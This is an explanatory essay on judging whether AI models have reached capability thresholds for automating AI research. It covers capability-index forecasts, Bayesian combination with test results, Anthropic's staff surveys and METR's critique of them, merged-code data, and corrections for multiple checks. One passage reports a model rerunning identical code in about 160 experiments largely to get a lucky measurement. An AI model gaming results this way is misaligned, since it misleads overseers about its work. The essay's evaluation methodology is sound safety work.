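A capability index is a scale of this kind. *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks* (Ho, Denain and colleagues, 2025) describes the method behind the Epoch Capabilities Index, which the research group Epoch AI publishes. The method is meant to compare models that were never tested on the same benchmarks, since most benchmarks saturate within a few years.

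They give each model $m$ a capability $C_m$, and each benchmark $b$ a difficulty $D_b$ and a slope $\alpha_b$. The predicted score is

$$\frac{1}{1+e^{-\alpha_b(C_m-D_b)}}.$$

A model whose capability equals a benchmark's difficulty should score 50% on it. The benchmark's slope determines how quickly scores rise as models improve. Ho and colleagues estimated all the capabilities, difficulties and slopes together by fitting them to 1,324 scores from 179 models on 38 benchmarks. Models tested on several benchmarks link the easy ones to the hard ones. To fix the scale, the researchers gave one benchmark, WinoGrande, a difficulty of 0 and a slope of 1. The published index uses different units, and *Frontier Lag* lists Claude 3.5 Sonnet at 130 and GPT-5 at 150 in those units.

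The fit uses no release dates, yet the best models' capabilities rose in a roughly straight line over time, by 0.55 of the original units a year (95% interval 0.45 to 0.67). If the best current model scores 60% on a benchmark with a slope of 2, a year of average progress would raise the best score to about 82%. The interval for the pace gives a range of 79% to 85%, but this range covers only the uncertainty about the average trend, and a single model could easily fall outside it.

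The index also treats ability as a single number. Ho and colleagues found that it predicted too low a score for Claude Sonnet 4.5 on SWE-bench Verified and too high a score for Gemini 2.0 Flash. A forecast for a coding-heavy suite could therefore be too low for one developer's models and too high for another's. Ho and colleagues also suspect that the index overstates the difficulty of the newest benchmarks, because few models have done well on them yet. It would probably overstate the difficulty of a new suite of research tasks too, so the forecast for a stronger model would be too low and a miss would be more likely.

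### Other methods and their errors

*Observational Scaling Laws and the Predictability of Language Model Performance* (Ruan, 2024) used about 100 public models to show that a few underlying dimensions of ability account for performance on many tests. On this view, model families differ only in how efficiently they turn training compute into ability. Scores on simpler tests predicted how well models such as GPT-4 would work as agents. A developer could use a new model's scores on cheap tests to forecast its score on the expensive research suite. This forecast depends less on the date, because a model that is well ahead of the trend should also do unusually well on the cheap tests.

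*Forecasting Frontier Language Model Agent Capabilities* (Pimpale, Højmark and colleagues, 2025) measured the errors of six forecasting methods. The study fitted each method to the older models in a set of 38 and predicted the newer models' scores on six benchmarks. Two methods predicted the score directly from the release date or the training compute. The other four first predicted a general measure of ability, either an Elo rating, based on people's votes between pairs of answers, or the first principal component, the combination of benchmark scores that best separates the models. The table gives the typical error (the root mean square) for the leading models, in percentage points.

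| General measure used | Forecast from release date | Forecast from training compute |
|---|---|---|
| None | 12.5 | 11.9 |
| Elo rating | 9.5 | 19.7 |
| First principal component | 8.2 | 10.5 |

Forecasts of research ability would probably have larger errors than these, because some of the test periods lasted only two months and the six benchmarks did not involve long research tasks. Pimpale and colleagues forecast that AI would match the expert baseline on RE-Bench in December 2026, with a 95% interval from August 2025 to May 2033. With a prior that wide, the verdict would depend almost entirely on the test results.

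### One test result, two forecasts

Let $f$ be the forecast and $s_f$ its standard deviation, and let $x$ be the measured score and $s_x$ its standard error. If both errors follow bell curves, the posterior has mean $m$ and standard deviation $s$, where

$$m=\frac{f/s_f^2+x/s_x^2}{1/s_f^2+1/s_x^2} \qquad\text{and}\qquad s=\frac{1}{\sqrt{1/s_f^2+1/s_x^2}}.$$

The more precise source gets more weight. For 13 passes out of 20, $x$ is 0.65 and $s_x$ is 0.107. Suppose the trend predicts a score of 0.70, with a standard deviation of 0.08. Then $m$ is 0.682 and $s$ is 0.064, and the probability that the true score is above the line is

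$$\Phi\!\left(\frac{0.682-0.60}{0.064}\right)\approx0.90.$$

If the trend instead predicts 0.50 with the same standard deviation, $m$ falls to 0.554 and the probability falls to about 0.24. With a 50% cut-off, one reviewer declares that the model has reached the capability level and the other doesn't, although both have seen the same 20 results.

The forecast has so much influence because it carries about as much information as 35 research tasks. The first reviewer was already 89% sure before the test, so the test made almost no difference, while the second went from 11% to 24%. Both did the arithmetic correctly but disagree about the forecast, so they should debate the forecast.

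### Keeping the prior honest

Before testing, the developer should fix the prior, including which earlier models and benchmarks to use and how far back the trend should go. These choices greatly affect the forecast. *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI* (Lorica, 2026) reports that METR's estimate of the acceleration at Anthropic ranged from 1.1 to 2.9 times, depending on how METR analysed the benchmarks.

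**The prior should be as wide as past forecast errors suggest.** The next table repeats the calculation for 13 passes, using three sizes of forecast error similar to the best, middling and worst in the study by Pimpale and colleagues.

| Standard deviation of the forecast | Probability of being above the line, forecast of 70% | Same, forecast of 50% |
|---|---|---|
| 8 points | 90% | 24% |
| 12.5 points | 81% | 44% |
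| 20 points | 74% | 57% |

With the widest prior, both reviewers would declare at a cut-off of 50%. Much of their disagreement came from trusting their forecasts too much.

**The prior should have less influence when the results contradict it.** A single bell curve does this badly. If the forecast is 70%, with a standard deviation of 8 points, and the model passes only 7 tasks, the calculation still gives a 34% probability that the model is above the line. A *mixture prior* allows for the forecast being wrong. For example, the developer could give 80% of the weight to the original forecast and 20% to a much wider one, with a standard deviation of 25 points. After 7 passes, the wider forecast's share of the weight rises to 63%, because it gave such a low score a higher probability, and the probability of being above the line drops to 14%. After 13 passes, which fit the original forecast well,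 the mixture gives 88%, almost the same as the single bell curve.

Reviewers should see the verdict under several priors, for example in a report of which forecasts would change it. With 13 passes and a standard deviation of 8 points, a developer with a 50% cut-off should declare that the system has reached the level if the forecast is above about 57%. That threshold falls to 44% for a cut-off of 10% and rises to 64% for a cut-off of 75%. Two reviewers who forecast 60% and 70% would therefore agree on the verdict if the cut-off is 50%, but not if it is 75%.

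**No result should count twice.** If the 20 tasks are part of the index that produced the forecast, the new model's 13 passes count in both the prior and the test. Under a uniform prior, this double counting would raise the probability from 65% to about 73% without any new evidence. Pimpale and colleagues avoided this by calculating the principal component without the benchmark they were predicting. Separate benchmarks can still share an error, for instance if the model trained on leaked answers to both. In that case, the developer should widen the prior further.

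### Forecasts that missed

Ho and colleagues tested their method by extending the trend as it stood in September 2024. Their forecast for the next year was slightly too low, probably because developers began training *reasoning models*, which work through a problem at length before answering. They chose that date because it was close to the worst case.

In *My AGI timeline updates from GPT-5 (and 2025 so far)*, the AI researcher Ryan Greenblatt (2025) recalls finding the arguments for very fast progress that year reasonably compelling. Such progress might have meant a model with a time horizon of 8 hours on METR's tasks by August, but no model reached that. The horizon was doubling about every 135 days, compared with 185 in 2024, so progress had sped up but there was no great leap.

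Several forecasts for 2026 were too low. In January, Ajeya Cotra predicted that the longest time horizon at the end of the year would be about 24 hours, with a 60% chance that it would be between 15 and 40 hours. The old trend implied somewhat less than 20 hours, but Cotra went higher in case the faster recent trend was right. In February, METR estimated about 12 hours for Claude Opus 4.6, with an interval from 5.3 to 66 hours. Cotra's follow-up, *i underestimated ai capabilities again*, raised the year-end guess to more than 100 hours.

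Mowshowitz reports that Greenblatt expected a speed-up of only 1.15 to 1.3 times in 2026, far below METR's later estimate of about a doubling at Anthropic. Greenblatt described a related mistake in Redwood Research's *AIs can now often do massive easy-to-verify SWE tasks* (April 2026). Greenblatt had expected time horizons on easily checked software tasks to be about 4 times as long as on METR's suite, but by then they seemed to be about 20 times as long. In *Updates from METR report* (2026), Davidson also found that AI was speeding up research much more than expected.

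Even a developer that forecasts the capability index correctly could badly overestimate how much of its researchers' work a model can do if it extrapolates from the index. Naam (2026), in *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong*, compared time horizons extrapolated from the index with those that OpenAI and Google had measured on their own staff's work. At an 80% success rate, the extrapolated horizons were 33 times as long as OpenAI's and 41 times as long as Google's.

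Forecasters who rely on the same data tend to err in the same direction. If five of them all predict values between 1.1 and 1.3, their agreement mostly reflects the shared data, so the prior should be considerably wider than that range.

### When the trend bends

If AI speeds up AI research, progress will be faster than the old trend just as models approach the research threshold. A straight-line forecast will then be too low for a threshold based on doing researchers' work. The problem is worse for a threshold based on the pace of progress, because a reviewer who starts from the old pace has almost assumed that the threshold hasn't been reached.

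Suppose a reviewer expects progress to run at 1.2 times its old pace, with a standard deviation of 0.1, and the data then give an estimate of 2.0 times, with a standard error of 0.4. The combined estimate is 1.25 times, and the probability that the pace has at least doubled is practically zero. If the reviewer had instead given a 20% probability to a bend in the trend, with the pace after a bend centred on 2.0 times with a standard deviation of 0.5, the same data would raise the probability of a bend to 51% and the probability of at least a doubling to 26%. With a 10% cut-off for the probability of a doubling, a developer would declare that the level had been reached under the second forecast, but it would not do so under the first at any sensible cut-off.

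Ho and colleagues simulated a doubling in the pace of AI progress and found that their method usually detected it within two to three months at moderate noise levels. But the method also reported an acceleration in 38% of simulations that had none. If a reviewer gives a doubling a 20% chance beforehand, a detection should raise that to only about 40%, even if the method never misses a real one. Ho and colleagues recommend treating a detection as a reason to investigate.

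When applied to real models, the method found a break in the trend in April 2024, after which progress ran at 1.95 times the earlier pace. AI agents were doing little research then, so a speedup is not necessarily caused by AI. In a November 2026 comment in *nostalgebraist's Shortform*, nostalgebraist argued that progress in OpenAI's models sped up about twofold in 2024 and that progress in Anthropic's did the same in late 2025, and asked whether Anthropic had benefited later from large-scale training in reasoning. A developer would get a different forecast if it used the industry's trend as its prior instead of the trend in its own models.

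The data may not show whether the trend has bent or jumped. dprkay (2026), in *dprkay's Shortform*, redrew the index chart for Anthropic's models and found that a one-off jump with Claude Mythos, followed by progress at 1.63 times the earlier pace, also fits quite well. A jump alone would leave later models a fixed distance above the old trend line, while a bend would make that distance keep growing. A mixture prior should include both possibilities until there are enough new models to tell them apart.

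Another approach is to forecast the pace from its causes. In Anthropic's example of a normal year, computing power and efficiency each triple. If computing power keeps growing at its usual rate, efficiency has to grow 27-fold in a year, three times as fast as usual on a logarithmic scale, to double the overall pace. Cotra (2026), in *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now*, uses a simple model in which researchers' labour and computing for experiments matter equally, so that efficiency improves with the square root of the labour speed-up. If AI makes researchers $L$ times as fast, the overall pace becomes

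$$\frac{1+\sqrt L}{2}$$

times the old one. Doubling it would require researchers to work nine times as fast, and Cotra thinks the figure is probably higher by now because the easiest improvements have gone. In *My picture of the present in AI*, Greenblatt estimated in April 2026 that research engineering at OpenAI and Anthropic was about 1.6 times as fast as it would be without AI. The formula turns that into an overall pace of only 1.13 times, so a low forecast for 2026 was easy to defend at the time. This kind of forecast doesn't assume that the old trend will continue, but it is only as good as the estimate of how much faster researchers are working.

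### Whether a forecast is enough

Anthropic's threshold allows a declaration based on expected progress, and the company used that option in November 2026. This option is useful because it takes months of data to show clearly that the pace of progress has doubled, and security work has to start sooner. The test may also have little chance of changing the verdict. If the forecast pass rate is 70%, with a standard deviation of 8 points, and the cut-off is 50%, the developer would hold off on declaring only after 8 or fewer passes out of 20. Under that forecast, a result that low has about a 2% chance.

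The main objection is that a trend describes models in general, while a declaration is usually about a particular model. A forecast from release dates would have given GPT-6.2 Astra and GPT-6.2 Sol the same score, although OpenAI declared only Astra to be at its High level. Anthropic's threshold also requires that AI be a plausible cause of the faster pace, which a trend doesn't show. Tadepalli (2026), in *I don't expect superintelligence in 2027*, thinks people have changed their views too quickly in response to METR's findings, and argues that more computing power for experiments is a likely cause of the acceleration.

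A developer can reasonably use a forecast to declare that a threshold for the pace of progress has been reached, as long as it publishes the forecast with its margin of error and says which results, by what date, would show the forecast to be wrong. For a threshold about what one model can do, a forecast can justify an early warning and more testing, but a response as drastic as halting development should normally wait for results from the model itself.

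Forecasts are a much weaker basis for deciding that a model has *not* reached a threshold. The low forecasts for 2026 would have supported that conclusion just as progress was speeding up. Even a forecast of 50%, with a standard deviation of 8 points, leaves an 11% chance that the model is above the 60% line. That is enough to declare the threshold reached if a miss is nine times as bad as a false alarm.

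## Adding expert judgment and staff surveys

Forecasts describe models in general, and test suites cover only the tasks that someone managed to write and score. A developer's researchers have other evidence about a new model, because they have given it real work and seen where it fails. In February 2026, Anthropic relied mainly on its researchers' opinions to decide whether Claude Opus 4.6 had reached the AI R&D-4 threshold, which describes a model that could do a junior researcher's whole job. The model had saturated most of the company's automated tests, so those tests could no longer rule out the capability.

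### The survey on Claude Opus 4.6

Anthropic asked 16 of its technical staff whether the model could become a drop-in replacement for an entry-level researcher within three months, given better tools and scaffolding (the software that organises a model's work). Earlier surveys had gone to heavy users, whose jobs may be unusually easy to automate, so this time the company added people from general research channels and from infrastructure and maintenance. It also acknowledged that people who have hardly used a model can't judge it well.

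Eleven of the 16 said such a replacement was unlikely. Three said it was likely with the improvements, and two said it was already possible. Several of these five had given other answers that were hard to reconcile with a yes, for instance that the model probably couldn't handle week-long tasks even with human help. Anthropic contacted all five and reported that each had either been thinking of an easier or different threshold or had become more pessimistic on reflection. The published result was that 0 of 16 believed the model could become a replacement.

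Anthropic does not report contacting the other 11. Some of them may have had too high a threshold in mind, such as replacing a senior colleague, and might have changed their answer from no to yes after a conversation. Correcting misunderstandings only among people who gave one answer will shift the total, even if every conversation is fair.

The company openly called the case "more tenuous than for any previous model" and expected models in the near future to cross the threshold. It also wrote the report on sabotage risk that its policy would have required if it had declared the threshold crossed, so failing to recognize a crossing would have done less harm than usual.

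METR's *Review of “Risks from automated R&D” section in the Anthropic Risk Report* (2026), published in May, examined the survey using its questions, which Anthropic shared privately, and summaries of the follow-up conversations. One of the five people contacted never directly answered the question. Anthropic told METR that this person "was clearly answering something different", but its risk report had counted the missing answer as a no. METR's more accurate version is that 15 people put the chance below 50% after the follow-ups and one did not answer directly. The survey had also asked about "modest" scaffolding improvements, but the risk report left out "modest", which made the result sound slightly stronger than it was. METR expected Anthropic to correct both points.

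A more serious problem was that the lowest answer on offer, "Unlikely within 3 mo (<50% chance)", covered every chance below 50%. Sixteen people who each thought the chance was 40% would have produced the same result as 16 who thought it was 1%. A developer that considers a miss nine times as bad as a false alarm should declare the threshold crossed at 40% but not at 1%. Mowshowitz made the same complaint in *Claude Opus 4.6*, arguing that a 10% chance is enough to treat the threshold as crossed.

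The survey's wording also favored a "no" answer. Its title named the safety level at stake, its opening line said that staff's answers would help rule that level in or out, and the key table asked about capabilities "that we don't expect to see". METR thought it reasonable to mention the purpose, but suspected that the framing made staff more likely to understate the model's capabilities. It had no reason to think that Anthropic had strongly pressured the five people it contacted, but noted that people may find it harder to give a worrying answer in a conversation than on a form. The AI governance researcher Seán Ó hÉigeartaigh, quoted in the first part of Mowshowitz's commentary, also saw potential for groupthink and professional pressure.

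METR nevertheless agreed that the risk of a catastrophe from Opus 4.6 automating research was very low. Its confidence came largely from its own tests of the model and from months of public use without credible reports that the model had automated any dangerous field of research. With only the evidence in Anthropic's original report, METR would probably have disagreed with the conclusion. It also pointed out that AI could be dangerous without fully automating research, because progress could speed up enormously if AI did all the engineering, experiments and analysis while people still chose the direction.

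### What 16 answers are worth

A reviewer can treat a survey like any other noisy test, by asking how likely the answers would be if the model had reached the threshold and if it hadn't. Suppose staff say yes 60% of the time about a model that has reached it and 15% of the time about one that hasn't. With $k$ yes answers out of $n$, the likelihood ratio is

$$\left(\frac{0.60}{0.15}\right)^{k}\left(\frac{0.40}{0.85}\right)^{n-k}.$$

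This assumes that people answer independently, but colleagues' answers are correlated because they read the same message channels and hear the same stories about the model's successes and failures. If the correlation between answers is 0.2, the formula for related tasks gives 16/(1 + 15 × 0.2), so the 16 answers are equivalent to about four independent ones. A rough correction is to raise the likelihood ratio to the power 4/16.

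| Result | Likelihood ratio, independent answers | Likelihood ratio, answers worth four |
|---|---|---|
| 5 of 16 say yes | 1 to 4 | 0.7 to 1 |
| 1 of 16 says yes | 1 to 20,000 | 1 to 12 |
| 0 of 16 say yes | 1 to 170,000 | 1 to 20 |

Agreement among 16 colleagues shouldn't make anyone 170,000 times surer of a conclusion. The ratio of 1 to 20 is far more believable and is still substantial evidence. Counting the person who never answered directly as a yes would weaken it only to 1 to 12, so Anthropic's miscount affected the accuracy of its report more than the verdict.

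The follow-ups matter much more. Suppose a reviewer starts with a 20% probability that the model has reached the threshold, and will declare that it has if the probability is above 10%. The first answers lower the probability to 15%, so the reviewer declares. The final answers lower it to about 1%, so the reviewer doesn't. The verdict therefore depends on how much weight the five follow-up conversations should get. The retractions are evidence only to the extent that people are more likely to back down when the model falls short of the threshold. If people would back down equally often either way, for example because they didn't want to be the only one holding up a release, the retractions are no evidence and the probability should stay at 15%.

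The assumed rates of 60% and 15% matter too. A developer can estimate the 15% rate from surveys about older models that later turned out to fall short, but nobody can measure the 60% rate until some model has reached the threshold. Mowshowitz doubts that the first model to reach it would get many answers above 50%. Perhaps only 30% of staff would say yes about such a model, against 5% for a weaker one. The next table again treats the 16 answers as worth four.

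| Share saying yes if reached / if not | 4 of 16 say yes | 0 of 16 say yes |
|---|---|---|
| 60% / 15% | 1 to 2.4 | 1 to 20 |
| 30% / 5% | 2.4 to 1 | 1 to 3.4 |

Ryan Greenblatt raised a related objection to the previous survey, on Claude Opus 4.5. Under Anthropic's rule at the time, the survey supported ruling the threshold out if most respondents thought the model couldn't automate a junior researcher's job and most put their own speed-up below threefold. Greenblatt replied that if even a quarter of staff thought the model could do the job, that would be strong evidence for a substantial chance that it could. A quarter saying yes is mild evidence against the capability on the first row's assumptions and mild evidence for it on the second row's. But a majority rule is hard to defend on either set of assumptions. With 18 respondents, the rule could still be satisfied if eight said yes, although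 even the first row's rates make that result about twice as likely if the model has reached the threshold than if it hasn't.

For Opus 4.6, Anthropic set no passing score in advance. It said only that it would expect a model at the threshold to get many yes answers across most or all of its research areas.

Anthropic ran another survey for Claude Mythos Preview, released in April 2026. One of 18 participants thought the model was already a drop-in replacement for an entry-level researcher or engineer, and four gave it a 50% chance of becoming one with three months of work on scaffolding. Anthropic suspected that these numbers would fall after a clarifying conversation, as they had for Opus 4.6, but it held none this time. Oddly, the share of worrying answers was 28%, close to the 31% in the first round for Opus 4.6, even though Mythos Preview was a much stronger model. With samples this small,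 the similarity could easily be chance. Staff may also expect more of a junior researcher as models take over the easier parts of the job.

Anthropic gave more weight to the judgment of its Responsible Scaling Officer, the executive in charge of the policy, who had talked to staff and watched them use the model. The company admitted that the basis for this judgment was hard to convey to outsiders. To illustrate it, the system card describes several failures, including one in which the model reran identical code in about 160 further experiments, largely to get a lucky measurement. A few such cases show convincingly that the model has a weakness, but not how often it matters or whether a junior researcher would do better on average.

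### How well people judge the help they get

METR had another reason to distrust the survey on Opus 4.6. In early 2025, it ran a trial in which 16 experienced open-source developers listed tasks from their own projects, and METR randomly decided whether they could use AI on each one. Tasks took 19% longer with AI (confidence interval 2% to 39%), according to an update by METR (2026), though the developers believed AI had made them about 20% faster.

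The slowdown result is now out of date because the tools have improved greatly. The gap of about 40 percentage points between belief and measurement is still informative, because METR knows of no other study that has compared the two in the same people doing the same work. METR has since tried to repeat the trial. From August 2025, 10 of the original developers and 47 new ones worked on more than 800 tasks. The estimates suggested a speed-up. Tasks took 18% less time for the original group (from 38% less to 9% more) and 4% less for the new developers (from 15% less to 9% more).

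METR considers these numbers unreliable. Many developers refused to take part because they didn't want to do half their work without AI, and METR had also cut the pay from $150 an hour to $50. Of those who did take part, 30% to 50% held back tasks they didn't want to do without AI. The experiment therefore left out many of the people and tasks that AI helped most, and the true speed-up was probably larger. Controlled trials will get harder to run as people come to depend on AI, so surveys will become more important, but there will be fewer trial results to check them against.

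The trial doesn't show that Anthropic's staff underestimated Opus 4.6 in the survey. Developers in the trial overestimated how much time AI saved them, and if the staff also overestimated AI, their scepticism that the model could replace a junior researcher should be more reassuring. But estimating how much time a tool saved is different from predicting what a model could do after three months of better scaffolding. METR was especially sceptical that people could make that prediction for a model they hadn't used much.

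Between February and April 2026, METR (2026) surveyed 349 technical workers about AI's effect on their work. It asked separately about speed and value, because someone might use AI to build an interactive dashboard that would have taken days by hand but hardly matters to the project. The median respondent reported a threefold gain in speed. The median reported gain in value was between 1.4 and 2 times across three differently worded questions.

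People's answers to the different questions were broadly consistent, and METR discarded only 10 of the original 359 responses, but consistent answers could still be wrong. METR looked closely at the seven people who reported at least a tenfold gain in value on two or more questions. For two of them, it could examine public results of their work, and it was confident that both had overstated the gain. METR's own staff reported the smallest gains of any group, perhaps because they knew about the trial. The sample is also far from random, since only about 2% of the people METR emailed replied.

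Vague questions make such numbers even harder to use. Anthropic reported in April that its staff estimated, on average, about a fourfold speed-up from Mythos Preview. In Redwood Research's *If Mythos actually made Anthropic employees 4x more productive*, Greenblatt complained that the company had not explained what the figure meant. It could mean that AI is as useful as having every employee do everything, including meetings and thinking, four times as fast. It could also mean that AI is as useful as having four times as many employees, which would help much less because people have to coordinate. Or it could mean that last week's work would have taken four times as long without AI, which counts work that nobody would have bothered to do by hand. Greenblatt's guess was 1.55 times on the first definition.

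Anthropic had also noticed that enthusiastic reports tend to look less impressive once checked. In the first weeks of internal use, staff credited Mythos Preview with several major research contributions. When the company checked, each contribution was real but smaller than they had thought, or of a different kind. In some cases, the model had reliably carried out an approach a person had specified. Anthropic acknowledges some selection bias, because it checked claims that the model had done something impressive but not claims that it had failed to.

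### What merged code implies

Usage data avoid the problem of asking people for their impressions. Anthropic reported that its contributors merged eight times as much code per day in the second quarter of 2026 as in 2021 to 2024. In July, Thomas Kwa, a METR researcher, worked out what this might say about research. If $M$ is the increase in code and $\beta$ is the share of time that researchers spent coding before AI, a standard economic model gives an increase in each researcher's total output of

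$$U=M^{\beta}.$$

If coding took half of researchers' time, $U$ is $\sqrt 8$, or about 2.8, even if AI doesn't help with anything else. The answer hardly changes if code substitutes for other work more or less easily than this model assumes. If other work were a strict bottleneck, researchers would have had no use for eight times as much code.

The calculation assumes that a line of code is worth as much as it used to be. In METR's 2025 trial, developers wrote between 1.2 and 2.6 times as many lines when they could use AI. If AI-written code is 1.83 times as long for the same function, the real increase in code is 4.4-fold and $U$ falls to about 2.1. If half of the remaining code is worth almost nothing, such as tools people build for fun, $U$ falls to about 1.5. Kwa settles on about 2.5, though some colleagues at METR disagree. Anthropic could narrow this range by measuring how much of the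 new code anyone uses.

As in Cotra's formula, the overall pace rises much less than the speed of the researchers. Greenblatt assumes that research progress grows with the speed of labour to the power 0.55, and that better algorithms account for two thirds of AI progress, with the rest coming from larger training runs. If researchers work $L$ times as fast, the overall pace is then

$$\frac{2L^{0.55}+1}{3}$$

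times the old one. Estimates of how large $L$ must be to double the pace differ widely.

| Estimate | Speed-up of researchers needed to double the pace |
|---|---|
| Greenblatt | About 5 times |
| AI Futures Project's model, as Greenblatt understands it | About 8 times |
| Cotra | 9 times |
| Anthropic, April 2026 | About 40 times |

Anthropic's figure of about 40 comes from its statement that the speed-up would have to be roughly ten times the fourfold one its staff reported. Greenblatt is very sceptical of this figure if Anthropic means that everyone works 40 times as fast. Anthropic may instead mean that self-reports exaggerate, so a survey result of 40 would correspond to a much smaller real speed-up.

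Kwa's first estimate of 2.8 gives an overall pace of about 1.5 times the old one by Greenblatt's formula and 1.3 times by Cotra's. So code output can rise eightfold while the overall pace stays well short of the doubling in Anthropic's current research threshold. The same count rose from 2.5 times the old level in late 2025 to 5.8 times in early 2026, so usage data are good for spotting change. But they are a poor basis for declaring that the threshold has been reached until someone has settled how much the code is worth.

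### Combining the sources

A developer may have a test score, a survey and usage data that support slightly different conclusions, and it needs a way to combine them into one probability that the system has reached the capability level. Suppose the developer starts with a probability of 5%, and each of the three sources alone would raise it to 20%.

| Method | Combined probability |
|---|---|
| Average the three probabilities | 20% |
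| Multiply the likelihood ratios, as if the sources were independent | 85% |
| The same, but with three sources worth 1.5 independent ones | 35% |

**Averaging** the three probabilities is right if the sources all reflect the same facts, such as one impressive week of debugging that raised the test score, the survey answers and the code count. The average can never be higher than the highest of the three, however much separate evidence there is.

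**Multiplying** treats each source as new information. Each one raised the odds from 1 to 19 to 1 to 4, a likelihood ratio of 4.75, and

$$\frac{1}{19}\times4.75^3\approx5.6,$$

which is a probability of 85%. The developer has to multiply the likelihood ratios and not the final odds. Multiplying three odds of 1 to 4 would give 1 to 64, or 1.5%, as if three pieces of evidence in favour of the capability had counted against it.

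Real sources usually fall between these extremes, and how much to discount them is a matter of judgment. Here all three methods lead to a declaration if the cut-off is 10%, but at 50% only multiplying at full strength does. A reviewer should therefore first ask whether the overlap between the sources could change the verdict.

**Weighting experts** helps when some people are better judges than others. The mathematician Roger Cooke devised a method that tests experts on questions whose answers the organisers know. It gives more weight to people whose stated ranges contain the truth about as often as they should and, among those, to people who give narrower ranges. Suppose one expert puts the probability that a system has reached the level at 10% and another puts it at 50%. The average is 30% with equal weights and 20% if the first expert gets three times the weight. If a miss is three times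 as bad as a false alarm, the cut-off for declaring the level reached is 25%, so the equally weighted average is above it and the other is below.

An AI developer could easily write suitable test questions. Before a model attempts 20 internal tasks, staff could predict which ones it will finish and how long a colleague will need to correct the results. However, someone who is good at predicting tasks that take a day may still be bad at predicting a whole job. With only 10 or 20 test questions, luck will also account for much of the difference between experts, so the experts' weights should stay fairly close to equal.

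**Structured discussion** can clear up misunderstandings without pushing people in one direction. In the Delphi method, participants answer privately, read one another's reasons without names attached, and then answer again. Anthropic had good reason to follow up with staff, since some had misread the threshold. But it spoke only to people on one side, and they knew who was asking. A developer that uses Delphi should also keep the first-round answers, because the second round will show more agreement than the evidence justifies.

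**Requiring every source to agree** is a simple rule that reduces one kind of error but increases the other. Suppose three independent sources are each wrong 20% of the time, whether or not the model has reached the threshold. If the developer declares the threshold reached only when all three results are positive, it raises false alarms for less than 1% of models below the threshold but misses 49% of those above it. If one positive result is enough, the two error rates swap. For a safety threshold, the reasonable choice is to require agreement before ruling the capability out. Under that rule, the survey alone could not have cleared Opus 4.6, because most of the automated tests no longer ruled the capability out.

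Multiplying the strengths of the sources, with an explicit discount for overlap, is the best general method because it makes the developer state how strong each source is and how much the sources overlap. If the reviewers can't agree on the discount, averaging is safe for sources that overlap heavily, but it understates the combined evidence when separate kinds of evidence all support the same conclusion.

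### Writing, sampling and blinding a survey

Respondents should answer the key question with a percentage, though METR suggests that adding an option such as "Very unlikely within 3 mo (<1% chance)" would also work. The question should also describe the job concretely enough that nobody has to guess the threshold. One version would be "What is the probability that, within three months, this model could do all the work of an entry-level researcher on your team, with no more correction than that person would need?" Questions about speed-up should be framed in terms of value, and METR recommends putting them to managers or people who study productivity, who may be less biased than individuals judging themselves. It also advises keeping the survey short, because many of its own respondents got tired.

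People disagree about whom to ask. Anthropic widened its sample for Opus 4.6 so that heavy users wouldn't dominate it. Greenblatt would rather survey employees who have thought carefully about what the terms mean, even if they aren't representative. A developer can do both by drawing people at random from every research area and reporting the answers of the well-informed ones separately. METR also wants developers to report how long each person had used the model and what access they had.

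A larger sample, which METR recommends, won't help much by itself. If the correlation between answers is 0.2, even 130 answers are worth fewer than five independent ones. If the correlation were 0.05, 16 answers would be worth about nine independent ones. The developer can reduce the correlation by choosing people from teams that rarely work together and collecting their answers before they discuss the model.

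Full blinding is difficult because researchers will usually recognise a model they work with every day. A developer can still give senior staff finished pieces of research without saying whether a junior colleague or the model produced them, and ask which ones meet the standard of the job. The developer can include work from an older model that everyone agrees falls short, to see how often staff wrongly say it meets the standard. Follow-up questions should go to everyone or to a random selection, and the interviewer shouldn't know people's first answers. An outside organisation could run the survey and withhold respondents' names from the employer, which would also make results from different companies easier to compare.

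Before anyone answers, the developer should write down which results would lead to which verdict. Under the assumptions used above (yes rates of 60% and 15%, 16 answers counted as four independent ones, a 20% prior and a 10% cut-off), it would declare the threshold reached if five or more people answered yes. Anthropic received five yes answers before it messaged those people to clarify their answers.

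## Checking many thresholds at every release

A developer rarely checks only one threshold on one model, and each extra check is another chance to make a mistake. In May 2026, Anthropic assessed Claude Opus 4.8 for risks from chemical and biological weapons, automated AI research and high-stakes misalignment. A month later, it ran a similar round of assessments on Claude Sonnet 5. Google DeepMind (2024) began with early-warning tests in four domains. Google DeepMind (2025), an announcement extended in April 2026, introduced further levels to track in some domains.

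Suppose a developer checks ten thresholds at each of six releases, and each check has a 5% chance of a false alarm. If the 60 checks are independent, the chance of at least one false alarm is

$$1-(1-0.05)^{60}\approx0.95.$$

On average there will be three. A single release with ten checks already has a 40% chance of at least one.

This is a worst case, because it assumes that every capability is just short of its line. On the 20-task suite with a 60% line, a 5% test requires at least 17 passes to declare that a model has reached the line. A model just short of the line would pass 16 or more tasks 5.1% of the time, slightly over the limit, but 17 or more only 1.6% of the time. At that rate, 60 such checks produce at least one false alarm 62% of the time. If the true scores are all 50%, the chance of at least one false alarm is only 7%, so false alarms accumulate mainly when models are close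 to many lines at once.

### What the usual correction costs

The *familywise error rate* is the chance of at least one false alarm in a set of checks. The *Bonferroni correction* keeps it at or below $\alpha$ by limiting each of $m$ checks to a false-alarm rate of $\alpha/m$. For 60 checks and an overall limit of 5%, the limit for each check is about 0.08%.

| 5% limit on false alarms applies to | Passes needed out of 20 | Misses, true score 80% |
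|---|---|---|
| Each check | 17 | 59% |
| Each release of ten checks | 18 | 79% |
| All 60 checks | 19 | 93% |

With the full correction, the developer would miss 14 out of 15 models that are 20 points above the threshold. Arawjo recommends the Šidák correction for simultaneous confidence intervals on fewer than 100 items. Its significance level for each check is $1-(1-\alpha)^{1/m}$, which is so close to Bonferroni's that the developer would still need 19 passes.

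More tasks would help, but the developer would need many more. *Resolution Diagnostics for Paired LLM Evaluation* (2026) calculates that a Bonferroni correction for 40 comparisons between models multiplies the required sample by about 2.1. In the running example, a developer that wants an 80% chance of recognising a true score of 80% needs about 33 tasks per check without a correction and about 88 with one.

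### Holm, false discovery rates and error budgets

Several methods are less strict than Bonferroni. They start with each check's *p-value*, which is the chance of a score at least as high as the model's if its true score were exactly at the threshold. The developer sorts the p-values from smallest, $p_{(1)}$, to largest, $p_{(m)}$.

Under Holm's method, the developer works up from the smallest and declares as long as

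$$p_{(i)}\le\frac{\alpha}{m-i+1},$$

stopping at the first failure. The limit loosens because each correct declaration leaves one fewer threshold that could produce a false alarm. Holm's method controls the familywise error rate however the checks are correlated, according to FDA's *Multiple Endpoints in Clinical Trials* (2022), and it never declares less often than Bonferroni.

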